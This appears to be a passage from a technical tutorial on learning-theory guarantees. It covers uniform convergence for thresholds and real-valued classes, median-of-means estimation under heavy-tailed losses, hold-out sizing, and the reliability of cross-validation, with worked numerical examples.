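The figure for random signs comes from a random walk, without a cover or a chain. Once the observations are sorted, the signed sum for a threshold t is the position of a coin-tossing random walk after as many steps as there are observations at or below t. The Rademacher complexity is the average highest point of the walk divided by n, which is at most √(2/(πn)), or 0.80/√n. Doubling it and adding McDiarmid's term, with δ/2 for each direction, gives 2.95/√n, which falls to 0.1 at n = 873. Most of the slack comes from bounding the mean. For a continuous distribution, the expected largest gap in one direction is about 0.63/√n, but the bound on it is 1.60/√n.

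The two figures of 185 show that an uncountable class can have the same bound as a single hypothesis. Reeve's proof explains how. For a fixed λ > 0, define

M(t) = (1 + λ/F(t))^(nF̂(t)) / (1+λ)ⁿ.

1. For each t with F(t) > 0, M(t) has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With a suitable λ, this gives the usual exponential bound for one threshold.
2. Now move the threshold from right to left. Given the number of observations at or below s, each of them is also at or below a smaller t with probability F(t)/F(s), independently of the others.
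3. It follows that the expected value of M(t), given everything to the right of t, equals the current value of M. Such a process is called a martingale.
4. Doob's maximal inequality says that a non-negative martingale with mean 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. That is the same probability as in step 1, but it covers the whole path.

Reeve shows that the same λ works for every threshold, and that the resulting bound on the largest value of F̂(t) − F(t) is the bound for the worst single threshold. The proof does not use a list of thresholds or a union bound over them.

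Covering every threshold still takes more observations than covering one. Around 100 are enough for a single threshold at the median, while all thresholds of a continuous distribution require about 180, a little less than twice as many. The two bounds give equal figures despite this difference because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for one threshold, while the bound for all thresholds is nearly exact.

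The analyst who searches for the threshold where F̂ disagrees most with a theory can therefore rely on the original 185 observations, but needs this theorem to justify doing so. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the same band around F̂ to bound quantities such as quantiles. With 185 observations, for example, the median of a continuous X lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the sample, give or take one observation, with 95% confidence.

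Reeve's argument works because thresholds, unlike linear rules on several features, have a natural order, so one sweep passes through all of them.

### Real-valued classes

A class that predicts numbers may have no finite VC dimension to work with, so we need a measure that ignores small differences. Fix a scale γ. A class fat-shatters the points x₁, …, xₙ at this scale if there are levels r₁, …, rₙ such that, for every way of marking the points "high" or "low", some function f in the class has

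f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at the high points and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at the low points.

The same levels must work for every marking. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest number of points that the class fat-shatters. (Some authors write γ where this definition has γ/2.) For functions with values 0 and 1, the dimension at scale γ = 1 is the VC dimension.

A finite fat-shattering dimension at scale γ can't guarantee an error below γ. For example, the class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ doesn't fat-shatter even one point, because two such functions never differ by as much as γ. Its dimension is therefore 0. But if X has a continuous distribution, then for any sample the class contains a function that is almost 0 on the sampled points and almost γ everywhere else. This function's sample average is nearly γ below its true mean, no matter how large the sample is.

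The best we can hope for is therefore an error of γ + ε, where more data reduces ε. For functions with values between −1 and 1 whose class has dimension d at scale γ, Alon, Hanneke, Moran and Waknine proved in October 2026 that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice. This is the same rate as for classification, and they proved that it can't be improved in general.

No earlier result achieved both the rate and the scale. Work from the 1990s guaranteed an error of Cγ + ε, for some constant C > 1, with extra logarithmic factors in the sample size. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023) removed the logarithms but kept the constant C. A 2026 paper by Aiyer and colleagues reached γ + ε but kept logarithms. The constant matters because more data can't reduce it. With C = 5 and γ = 0.1, the error bound never goes below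 0.5. Lowering that limit to 0.1 requires working at the finer scale of 0.02, where the dimension may be far larger or infinite.

The obstacle was in the chaining. Alon and colleagues build covers with a radius just above γ/2. In the standard argument, the part of the bound that doesn't shrink with n is four times the smallest radius. Symmetrization doubles this, which gives an error of 4γ. Part of the loss arises because each chaining step goes between approximations from two covers, and these may be as far apart as the sum of the covers' radii. If the radii are 0.11 and 0.10, the step can be 0.21 long. Adding covers with radii closer to 0.10 doesn't help much, since each step can still be about 0.20 long.

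They move the representatives. Suppose the chain has approximated a function by y to within R, and x, from the next cover, approximates it to within a smaller radius r. The function then lies in both the ball of radius R around y and the ball of radius r around x. The overlap of these balls fits inside a ball of radius r whose center is at most √(R² − r²) from y, so this center can replace x. In the example, the step shrinks from 0.21 to 0.046, and it goes to zero as the radii approach each other. Moving the centers makes the covers larger, because each new position depends on the earlier choices, but this affects only the constant in front of the integral. The part that doesn't shrink is now exactly the smallest radius, γ/2, which symmetrization doubles to γ.

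### Bounds that shrink with the error

So far the allowed gap has been the same for every hypothesis. But a rule that errs on 1% of inputs has a much less variable sample error than one that errs on half of them, and a simultaneous bound can take this into account. *Revisiting local regression* (2026) quotes an explicit version: with probability at least 1−δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ √( 4 L(h) ln(4 m_H(2n)/δ) / n ).

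L(h) appears on both sides, and solving for it gives a bound that depends on the sample error. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.041 at a sample error of 0, 0.050 at 0.01, 0.088 at 0.1 and 0.125 at 0.25. At 0.25 the ordinary bound is tighter, with a width of 0.097. Panchenko points out in *Some extensions of an inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis* that bounds of this type interpolate between a rate of 1/n at zero error and 1/√n when the error is large.

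Chaining improves these bounds as well, but it doesn't remove every logarithm. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, start from a bound that they derive from work of Li, Long and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it limits the gap to

√( L̂(h,S) · (d ln(e/L̂(h,S)) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

When the sample error is a constant such as 0.3, its logarithm is also a constant, so the bound again has the optimal rate. The logarithms remain for rules with small errors. Roughly speaking, this is because a class can contain many rules with error τ that err in almost entirely different places. These rules behave like independent candidates, and chaining does not help because they are no closer than τ to each other.

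Whether this happens depends on the class. Kontorovich and Larsen studied halfspaces, which are linear rules that predict one label on each side of a line, plane or higher-dimensional boundary. The logarithms are necessary in two or more dimensions if the boundary can lie anywhere. In the plane, their construction places k points evenly on a circle and gives them all the same correct label. A line can separate any one point from the rest. With k = 1,500 and 10,000 uniform draws, there is an 85% chance that the sample misses at least one point. The rule that mislabels only a missed point has no errors on the sample and a true error of 1/1,500, or 0.00067. As n grows, the best choice of k makes this error a multiple of (ln n)/n. In higher dimensions, they use one circle for each pair of coordinates, which introduces the factor d.

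If the line must pass through the origin, the logarithm disappears. Such a halfspace in the plane is called homogeneous, and only its angle matters. Suppose some homogeneous halfspace labels every example correctly. As its line turns clockwise, the double wedge of mislabeled inputs grows, so each wedge contains all the smaller ones. If the sample has no points in some wedge of probability above ε, it also has none in the smallest wedge whose probability is at least ε, which happens with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ. The same holds counterclockwise, so a union bound over two events covers the whole infinite class. With probability at least 1−δ, every homogeneous halfspace with no errors on the sample has a true error of at most ln(2/δ)/n, which is 0.00037 for 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

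For halfspaces that do make errors, Kontorovich and Larsen divide the class into bands by true error: from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. Within one band the gap is at most a constant times

√( L̂(h,S) ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ)/n,

again without a logarithm of the error. But nobody knows which band a trained rule belongs to, so a useful bound must hold for all of them. About log₂ n bands matter. Dividing δ among them, with a share of 1/(i(i+1)) for the i-th, replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1/δ) plus a term of order ln ln n. (For general halfspaces this step adds nothing to the order, because the logarithm of the error is already larger.)

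Kontorovich and Larsen proved that the extra term is necessary, although it looks like an artifact of a wasteful union bound. They again put points evenly on a circle, this time about n/ln ln n of them. For a large constant B, they turn the correct line past B points, then B², then B³.

1. Each of these rules mislabels all the points that the previous one does, and more. The newly mislabeled points form separate groups, each about B times as large as the one before. The number of groups is of order ln n.
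2. If a group should contain μ of the sampled points on average, it falls short by a multiple of √(μ ln ln n) with a probability of at least one over the number of groups.
3. The groups don't overlap, so a shortage in one doesn't make shortages in the others more likely. With at least some constant probability, one or more groups fall that far short.
4. The smaller groups contain too few points for a surplus there to make up the shortage. The rule that mislabels everything up to and including the short group therefore has a sample error that is too low by a multiple of √(L̂(h,S) ln ln n / n).

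According to Kontorovich and Larsen, this is the first proof that a guarantee for all levels of error at once must be looser than a guarantee for one level. Reeve's results for distribution functions include a similar term. A version of the bound that narrows where F is close to 0 or 1 has roughly ln((ln n)/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

The ln ln n term is small in practice. It is 2.2 for 10,000 examples and 3.0 for a billion, about the same as ln(1/δ) at 95% confidence.

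## Heavy-tailed losses: splitting the sample into blocks

Hoeffding's inequality, the random split of a pool and McDiarmid's inequality all require losses in a bounded range. Many common losses are unbounded, such as the squared error of a regression rule or the distance from a data point to the nearest cluster center. Suppose we know only that the loss of every hypothesis has a variance of at most σ². The sample average then gives a poor simultaneous bound, but averaging the same losses differently gives a bound that, like the finite-class bound, depends only logarithmically on the number of hypotheses.

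### What goes wrong with the sample average

If we assume only that the losses have finite variance, we are back to Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a width of σ/√(nδ), and the union bound again multiplies this width by √M. A cleverer proof wouldn't help much, because some distributions come close to attaining Chebyshev's bound, as Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) point out in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

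Suppose there are a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples. Each hypothesis has a loss of about 447,000 on its own rare type of input, which makes up five in a trillion inputs, and a loss of 0 on everything else. Its variance is 1 and its true error is practically zero. But if its rare input appears once in the sample, its sample error is about 45. There is a 4.9% chance that this happens to at least one hypothesis, and the union bound with Chebyshev's inequality also gives a width of 45 at 95% confidence.

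The variance may also be infinite. Suppose we know only that the mean of |loss − L(h)|ᵖ is at most v, for some p between 1 and 2. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, show that the sample average is then within ε of L(h) with probability at least 1−δ once

n ≥ (2v/(δεᵖ))^(1/(p−1)).

At p = 1.5 the exponent 1/(p−1) is 2, so covering 1,000 hypotheses in place of one multiplies the required sample by a million.

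### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator splits the sample into κ blocks of m examples, averages the losses in each block, and returns the median of the κ averages. Several researchers proposed versions of it independently, starting with Nemirovsky and Yudin in the 1980s.

Suppose a hypothesis has nine losses, split into three blocks: 1, 2, 3; 2, 90, 1; and 3, 1, 3. The sample average is 11.8, although eight of the nine losses are 3 or less. The block averages are 2, 31 and 2.33, so median-of-means gives 2.33. It would still give 2.33 if the 90 were 90,000.

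That isn't always an improvement. If the loss really is 90 one time in nine and 2 otherwise, the true error is 11.8, but median-of-means with three blocks of three returns 2 on 79% of samples. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the loss has a standard deviation of about 28 and three examples per block are far too few to average out that much variation.

The proof for a hypothesis fixed in advance takes three steps:

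1. A block average has variance at most σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses L(h) by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4.
2. The median can miss by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks do.
3. The blocks share no examples, so they miss independently. Count 1 for each block that misses and 0 for each that doesn't. These counts are bounded even though the losses are not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. The share of misses has a mean of at most 1/4 and reaches 1/2 with probability at most exp(−2κ(1/4)²) = exp(−κ/8).

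Taking κ = 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, gives a width of about σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n). For M hypotheses we replace δ with δ/M as usual, and M again appears only inside the logarithm:

κ = 8 ln(M/δ), with a width of about σ√(32 ln(M/δ)/n).

With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the median-of-means width is 0.098 for one hypothesis, 0.179 for 1,000 and 0.232 for a million. For one hypothesis, Chebyshev's inequality gives the plain average a smaller width, 0.045. Median-of-means has the smaller width when there are nine or more hypotheses.

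If only the p-th moment is finite, step 1 changes but steps 2 and 3 stay the same. The average over a block of m = (8v/εᵖ)^(1/(p−1)) examples is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/4. For p = 1.5, v = 1 and ε = 0.1, each block has 64,000 examples, and the total is 1.5 million for one hypothesis and 5.1 million for 1,000 hypotheses. The bound for the sample average requires 1.6 million examples for one hypothesis and 1.6 trillion for 1,000.

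A similar contrast exists in online learning, where a learner repeatedly weights the advice of K experts and sees all their losses after each round. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) proves that if the losses have a finite p-th moment, for any p between 1 and 2, the best achievable excess loss over the best expert grows with K only as a power of ln K. It also proves that existing algorithms designed for finite variance do worse when the variance is infinite. At p = 1.5, their excess loss is larger by a factor of K^(1/6), ignoring logarithms, and this factor is 10 for a million experts. The paper's new algorithms truncate extreme losses to limit their influence and do not use blocks.

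### Infinite classes and a second ghost sample

For an infinite class we again need a finite list. Høgsgaard and Paudice obtain one from a ghost-sample argument that swaps whole blocks. A block is bad for h if its average differs from L(h) by more than ε. The median-of-means estimate can differ from L(h) by more than ε only if at least half of the blocks in S are bad for h.

The ordinary proof uses one ghost sample to replace L(h), but Høgsgaard and Paudice use two, each with κ blocks. The blocks of the first, S′, are exchanged at random with those of S, and the second, S″, replaces L(h). A single ghost sample can't serve both purposes. If it replaces L(h) and we compare each of its blocks with the matching block of S, exchanging the two blocks doesn't change the distance between their averages, so random exchanges can't show that many large distances are unlikely. If we use it only for exchanges,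 they do have an effect, because nearly all of its blocks should be good while half of those in S are bad. But "good" and "bad" are then still defined by L(h), and two hypotheses with identical losses on both samples can have different true errors.

1. Suppose that at least half of the blocks in S are bad for some h. This h doesn't depend on S′ or S″. The blocks are large enough for a fresh block average to be within ε/16 of L(h) with probability at least 99.5%. So with probability at least 1/2, more than 98% of the blocks in S′ are that accurate, and the same is true of S″, independently. Together these two conditions cost a factor of 4.
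2. Now compare the i-th blocks of S and S′ with the i-th block of S″. At least 48% of the averages in S are more than 15ε/16 from their reference, while over 97% of those in S′ are within ε/8 of theirs.
3. Fix the three samples and replace h with a representative from a finite cover. In all but 0.32% of the block positions, the representative's losses must be within ε/16 of h's, averaged over the block. In the remaining positions they may differ by any amount. After the replacement, at least 47% of the averages in S are still more than 3ε/4 from their reference, but fewer than 4% of those in S′ are.
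4. For each i, toss a fair coin to decide whether the i-th blocks of S and S′ change places. This leaves the joint distribution as it was. At least 47% of the pairs contain an average that is far from its reference, and each of these pairs puts such an average into S′ with probability at least 1/2. On average S′ therefore receives one in nearly a quarter of its blocks. The chance that it receives them in fewer than 4% is at most exp(−κ/50).
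5. A union bound over the N representatives completes the proof.

The exemption in step 3 lets the argument handle unbounded losses. One enormous input can make the losses of two similar rules very different, so there might be no finite cover that is accurate on every block. The cover can be inaccurate on a few blocks without breaking the argument, because the imbalance between S and S′ is so large.

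### What the theorem requires

The result is that with probability at least 1−δ, median-of-means is within ε of L(h) for every h in H, provided that

m ≥ (400 · 16ᵖ · v/εᵖ)^(1/(p−1)) and κ ≥ 50 ln(8N/δ).

There must also be at least 7,002 blocks, and enough of them for the cover to exist with high probability. Leaving that last condition aside, the sample complexity is of order

(v/εᵖ)^(1/(p−1)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

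When the variance is finite, this is the usual 1/ε² times the logarithm of the cover's size. As p falls toward 1, greater accuracy requires much larger blocks. Halving ε multiplies the block size by 4 at p = 2, by 8 at p = 1.5 and by 2,048 at p = 1.1. According to Høgsgaard and Paudice, the dependence is optimal up to logarithms when N grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

The constants are enormous. With variance 1 and ε = 0.1, each block needs 10.24 million examples. At 95% confidence there must be at least 7,002 blocks, so the total is at least 71 billion examples, compared with 32,000 for a finite class of 1,000 hypotheses. Because of this minimum, the size of the cover has no effect until N exceeds about 10⁵⁸. Høgsgaard and Paudice did not try to optimize these numbers, and some of the slack is easy to find. For instance, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the pairs in step 4 gives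 exp(−κ/6), although the minimum of 7,002 blocks would remain because it comes from step 1.

### Clustering and regression

In k-means clustering, the learner chooses k centers and pays the squared distance from each data point to the nearest one. If the centers can be anywhere, no fixed ε can work for all of them, because moving the centers far away makes both the cost and its fluctuations arbitrarily large. Høgsgaard and Paudice therefore rescale the loss. Their guarantee limits the error in the estimated cost of every set of centers to ε/2 times the sum of its true cost and the variance of the data. For data with D coordinates, the sample complexity is of order

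(v/εᵖ)^(1/(p−1)) · (Dk ln k · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

where v now bounds the p-th moment of the rescaled loss.

An earlier bound for the sample average, by Bachem and colleagues, requires a finite fourth moment and has an overall factor of 1/δ. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes that bound at least 50 times larger, whereas the new bound depends on ln(1/δ), which increases by about 4. However, the new bound has an extra factor of ln(1/ε), and its constants are even worse than those in the general theorem. At 95% confidence, the condition for the cover to exist requires about 780 million blocks.

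The regression result covers linear rules with weight vectors of length at most W and any continuous loss, and it shows how a cover of most blocks comes about. By Markov's inequality, few blocks contain a very large input or label. In all the other blocks the prediction errors stay within a bounded interval. A continuous loss can't change abruptly there, so a fine enough grid of weight vectors serves as the cover. For a loss that changes at most Λ times as fast as the prediction, the sample complexity is of order (D ln(WΛ/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε^(p/(p−1)), with D the number of features and the moments treated as constants. (Høgsgaard and Paudice state the theorem for labels that are independent of the inputs, which would make regression pointless, but this argument doesn't need that assumption.)

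### Choosing the number of blocks

With more blocks, it is less likely that half of the block averages miss the mean, but each block is smaller and its average noisier. For a fixed hypothesis and κ blocks, the failure probability is exp(−κ/8) and the width is 2σ√(κ/n). With σ = 1 and 10,000 examples, 24 blocks give a width of 0.098 at 95% confidence. With 240 blocks, the failure probability drops to about 10⁻¹³, but the width rises to 0.31. One block gives the sample average, and n blocks give the sample median, which may be far from the mean however large n is.

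The best choice is therefore the smallest κ that the union bound permits, which depends on both δ and the number of hypotheses or representatives. An analyst who sets κ for one hypothesis and then compares a million has too few blocks, whatever the sample size. Lugosi and Mendelson show that some dependence on δ is unavoidable when only the variance is known to be finite, because no single estimator then achieves a width of order σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) at widely different confidence levels. If the third moment is also finite, one value of κ, of order √n, works for a wide range of δ.

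Corrupted data also impose a minimum on the number of blocks, κ. An adversary who can change a fraction α of the examples can spoil up to αn blocks, so κ must exceed 2αn. Each block then contains fewer than 1/(2α) examples, however large the sample is. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved that the error levels off at order σ√α, and that no estimator achieves a smaller order when finite variance is the only assumption.

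### Trimmed means and Rademacher complexity

A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest losses of each hypothesis and averages the rest. Oliveira and Resende (2023) proved a simultaneous bound for it in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*. With clean data and 95% confidence, their rule drops four losses at each end. This number depends on the confidence level but not on the class. The size of the class enters the bound through the expected largest gap between a hypothesis's sample average and its true mean. The bound has a large constant, at least 384. For variance 1 and 10,000 examples, its confidence term alone is 7.8.

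Trimming has an advantage when the data are corrupted but otherwise well behaved. For light-tailed (sub-Gaussian) distributions, de Juan and Mazuelas found that the error levels off at order α^(2/3) for median-of-means and at the smaller order α√(ln(1/α)) for a trimmed mean. In Oliveira and Resende's simulations, a regression method based on trimmed means often did better than both least squares and methods based on median-of-means.

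Rademacher complexity gives much smaller constants for median-of-means itself. Replacing one block changes the share of bad blocks by at most 1/κ for every hypothesis, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to the largest such share even when the losses are unbounded. Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu (2018), in *Robust classification via MOM minimization*, study the learner that picks the hypothesis with the lowest median-of-means loss. If the loss changes no faster than the prediction and the data are clean, the learner's true error exceeds the lowest in the class by at most

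4 · max(4R, 2θ√(κ/n)),

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−κ/8). R is the average Rademacher complexity of the predictions, and θ is the largest root-mean-square prediction in the class. For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, on inputs whose root-mean-square length is 1, the excess is at most 0.44 with 10,000 examples and 30 blocks.

To turn this into a sample size, we need to know how R shrinks as n grows. Høgsgaard and Paudice note that this is hard to work out for some unbounded classes, including k-means with unrestricted centers and regression with general continuous losses. For those classes, their cover gives an explicit rate.

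## Held-out data: how much to set aside and what it buys

If we train on one part of the data and test on the rest, we can bound the trained model's error without needing a bound for every hypothesis in H. The bound depends on how many models we test but not on the size of H.

### What the test guarantees

Divide the n examples into a training part T and a held-out part V of m examples, without looking at their contents. Train K models ĥ₁, …, ĥ_K on T by any methods whatever. With probability at least 1−δ, every one of them satisfies

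L(ĥᵢ) ≤ L̂(ĥᵢ,V) + √(ln(K/δ)/(2m)).

Given T, the K models are fixed and do not depend on V, so the finite-class bound applies with M = K.

With 10,000 examples, 2,000 of them held out, and δ = 0.05, the held-out bound has a width of 0.027 for one model, 0.050 for 1,000 and 0.065 for a million. For linear rules on nine features (d = 10), the better of the two ghost-sample bounds has a width of 0.097 with all 10,000 examples. The learner would have to test about 10¹⁵ models before the held-out bound became that wide.

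However, the held-out bound holds only for the K models on the list, while the VC bound holds for every linear rule, including one trained on all the data. If the learner keeps the model with the lowest held-out error, its true error is within about two widths of the lowest among the K, but all K may be far worse than the best rule in H. The test would show that they are bad, and it wouldn't help the learner find a better one.

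In exchange, the held-out bound needs no assumption about the class or the training method. In the birthday problem with 2,000 students, the VC bound gives no information. If the learner trains on 800 of its 1,000 draws and holds out 200, it sees about a third of the students and guesses for the rest, so its true error is about 0.34. Its error on T is zero, but its error on V will be near 0.34, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.42.

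The premise that V had no influence on the models is easy to break by accident. If one patient contributes scans to both parts, the held-out scans are not independent of T. If somebody adjusts a model after seeing the test results, the adjusted model is not one of the K, and reusing V to test it needs a different analysis.

The bound for each model must also come with an explicit failure probability, so that the bounds can be combined into one that covers all the models. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, points out that knowing how fast each model's error shrinks as n grows is not enough for this if the number of models also grows with n.

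Learners can also use held-out data instead of complexity penalties to choose between small and large classes. According to Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, every penalty-based method has a large error on at least one of two particular types of model selection problem, while selection by held-out error does well on both.

### How large the held-out part should be

More held-out data gives a narrower test but a worse model. Suppose that training on n examples leaves the model's true error A/√n above the best achievable, and that testing on n examples has width B/√n, where B = √(ln(K/δ)/2). If the learner holds out a fraction x, the upper bound it can announce exceeds the best achievable error by roughly

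(1/√n) · ( A/√(1−x) + B/√x ).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives A/(1−x)^(3/2) = B/x^(3/2), so the best fraction satisfies

x/(1−x) = (B/A)^(2/3).

The sum at that point is (A^(2/3) + B^(2/3))^(3/2)/√n. The sample size cancels from the ratio, so under these assumptions the best fraction is the same for a thousand examples as for a million. If A is eight times B, the ratio is 1/4, which is the conventional 80/20 split.

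For an easy problem with A = 1 and a single model to test, B = 1.22 at 95% confidence, and the best fraction to hold out is 53%. With 10,000 examples, the two terms add up to 0.031, compared with 0.039 if the learner holds out only 20%.

Now let A = 20, which is about what the ghost-sample bound guarantees for linear rules on nine features (twice its width of 0.097 at 10,000 examples). Let the learner compare 1,000 models, so that B = 2.23. The best fraction to hold out falls to 19%, and the total is 0.273. Any fraction from 10% to 30% adds less than 0.01 to that total, but an equal split raises it to 0.314.

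An equal split rarely ruins the test itself. Testing on n/2 examples instead of n fresh ones widens the interval by a factor of √2, from 0.012 to 0.017 when n = 10,000 and one model is tested. If a fraction x of the data is held out, the factor is 1/√x, which is 2.2 for 20% and 3.2 for 10%.

The formula depends on the assumed shape of the learning curve. If some rule in the class makes no errors, the excess error from training on limited data can fall like A/n instead of A/√n. The best share for training then shrinks as the sample grows, roughly like n^(−1/4). With A = 10 and one model to test, that share is 31% for 10,000 examples and 12% for a million. Few people would split their data like that, because the sum gives uncertainty and error equal weight. Someone who plans to use the model and wants only a rough check on it should train on more.

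*A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation* (Kearns, 1997) is an early analysis of this question. It bounds the error of a learner that has to choose the right number of parameters, using two curves. The approximation rate is how closely a rule with a given number of parameters can match the target, and the estimation rate is how much training error and true error differ at that number. Holding out more data increases this difference but doesn't affect the approximation rate, so A in the formula above stands in for a quantity that depends on the number of parameters chosen.

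McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, treat the choice as a decision problem for regression with squared error. They subtract the part of the loss that comes from noise in the outcome, which no model could predict. For noise of variance σ² and a model whose predictions have mean squared distance E from the true function on the test inputs, the variance of the resulting test estimate is

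4σ²E/m.

They prove this for symmetric noise and give a bound with 16 in place of 4 for other noise. Expanding the square shows that 4 is enough whenever the noise terms are independent with mean zero, because the σ² terms cancel and the rest is linear in the noise. The best hold-out size minimizes E plus this variance, where E grows as the training part shrinks.

The rule is difficult to apply because the best size depends on σ², which the data don't determine without further assumptions. In McAlinn and Takanashi's applications, which include a genomics problem, the scientific conclusions could also change materially with σ². The rule also adds a loss to a squared loss, so the result depends on the units of the outcome. For example, switching from meters to centimeters multiplies σ² by 10,000. It is safer to treat σ² as the analyst's tolerance for uncertainty, an interpretation McAlinn and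 Takanashi also offer, than as a property of the data.

### Swapping the roles

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. The learner divides the data into k equal folds and trains k models, each on all the folds but one. It then tests each model on the fold left out of its training, so each of the n examples is used for testing exactly once. The cross-validation estimate is the average of the k test errors. With five folds, each model trains on 80% of the data.

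The fold errors are dependent, so their average is not equivalent to a test on n fresh examples. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. Each fold's test examples are also training examples for all the other models, so an unusual example can affect every term of the average.

In 1999 Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, worked out what survives this dependence. Their guarantee concerns a rule that picks one of the k models at random for each prediction, so its true error is the average of the k true errors. They proved three things:

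- The gap between the estimate and this true error has a variance, and higher moments, no larger than for a single held-out set of n/k examples.
- The inequality is strict when k is more than 2 and less than n, provided that there are finitely many possible examples, the order of the training examples doesn't matter, and a single held-out test isn't always exactly right.
- Hoeffding's inequality holds with n/k in place of n, so the width is √(k ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

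The proof uses convexity. The overall gap is an average of k fold gaps, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. Each fold gap on its own behaves like the gap in an ordinary held-out test. The proof doesn't use any relationship between the folds, so it can't show a benefit from having k of them.

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed width is 0.027 with five-fold cross-validation and 0.039 with ten-fold. A test on 10,000 fresh examples would have a width of 0.012. With one example per fold (leave-one-out), the width exceeds 1.

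Leave-one-out can be that bad. Blum and colleagues repeat an example from Kearns and Ron, in which the learner predicts "positive" if it has seen an even number of positive examples and "negative" otherwise. Only leaving out a positive example changes the parity, so on any sample the n predictions are either all right or all wrong. If half of all examples are positive, the true error is 1/2, but the estimate is always 0 or 1.

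That rule is artificial, but the majority rule, one of the simplest sensible learners, has a milder version of the problem. It ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label was more common in training. If the labels are 100 fair coin tosses, every prediction has a true error of 1/2. When exactly 50 of them are heads, leaving out a head makes tails the majority, and vice versa. All 100 predictions are then wrong, so the leave-one-out estimate of the error is 100%. This happens on 8% of samples and raises the mean squared error of the estimate to 0.022, nine times the 0.0025 of a test on 100 fresh examples.

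*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) shows that, on such labels, the k-fold estimate of the majority rule's error has mean squared error of order √k/n. The paper also shows that for every learner that minimizes its sample error, and for each k, some distribution makes the mean squared error at least of this order. Testing one fixed rule on n fresh examples gives a mean squared error of at most 1/(4n). In the worst case, therefore, using five or ten folds increases the error by a constant factor, while with leave-one-out (k = n) the error shrinks only as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

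A small correlation is enough to cause this. Suppose that the true error is 1/2 and that every pair of fold gaps has correlation ρ. Each fold tests on n/k examples, so its gap has variance k/(4n), and the average of the k gaps has variance

(1 + (k−1)ρ) / (4n).

For the majority rule with 100 examples and leave-one-out, ρ is only 0.08, but it is multiplied by k−1, which is 99. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) describes the same effect as an effective number of folds, k/(1 + (k−1)ρ). At ρ = 0.5, this is 1.7 for five folds and 1.8 for ten. An analyst can't compute ρ directly from the k fold scores, because it describes gaps that involve the unknown true errors.

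Many learners behave better than the worst case. Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020) derived confidence intervals for the average true error of the fold models that become exact as n grows, under weak conditions on the learner's stability. A learner is stable, roughly, if a few examples have little influence on its predictions. These intervals did better than the most popular alternatives on real data. But they aren't guaranteed to hold at a given n, and they assume stability, which the held-out bound doesn't need.

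Blum and colleagues also analyzed progressive validation, which avoids the dependence on later examples. The learner sets aside m examples and tests on them one at a time, adding each to the training set after testing and then retraining. The i-th model is therefore trained on the first i−1 test examples but not the i-th. The differences between each model's true error and its loss on its test example are dependent, but each has mean zero given everything before it, which is enough for Hoeffding's proof. The bound therefore holds with the full m. It again applies to a model chosen at random, and the models are trained on about m/2 additional examples on average.

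Those extra examples can matter a lot. Suppose that one of 1,000 yes-or-no features always equals the label and the others are coin tosses. A learner discards every feature that has disagreed with a label and predicts by majority vote of the rest. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining random features, so the learner does little better than guessing until it has seen about ten examples, and then its predictions quickly become perfect.

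### Cross-validation against testing on the training data

Gorriz compared five-fold cross-validation with resubstitution, which means training on all the data and measuring the error on the same data. The motivation comes from brain imaging, where samples are small and one diagnosis may cover several distinct groups of patients. In cross-validation, the training data for a fold may include almost nobody from a small group, whereas resubstitution trains on every group in the sample.

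In one experiment, a linear classifier used two features to distinguish two simulated classes, each made up of two clusters. The true error was about 0.23 with 50 examples and 0.22 with 5,000. The table gives the average upper bound over repeated samples at 95% confidence.

| Bound | Tested on | n = 50 | n = 5,000 | Proved for this use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, for n fresh examples | training data | 0.381 | 0.239 | no |
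| Hoeffding, for n fresh examples | five folds | 0.395 | 0.239 | no |
| Hölder–Hoeffding | five folds | 0.609 | 0.261 | yes |
| VC | training data | 1.000 | 0.441 | yes |

Resubstitution gives a slightly lower bound at n = 50, and the difference disappears as the sample grows. But neither bound is proved. Gorriz acknowledges that Hoeffding's inequality needs a hypothesis fixed in advance, and uses simulation to check how often the bounds hold. Most held in about 95% of runs or more. The check is rough because each setting had only 60 runs, and even 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with a true rate of 94%.

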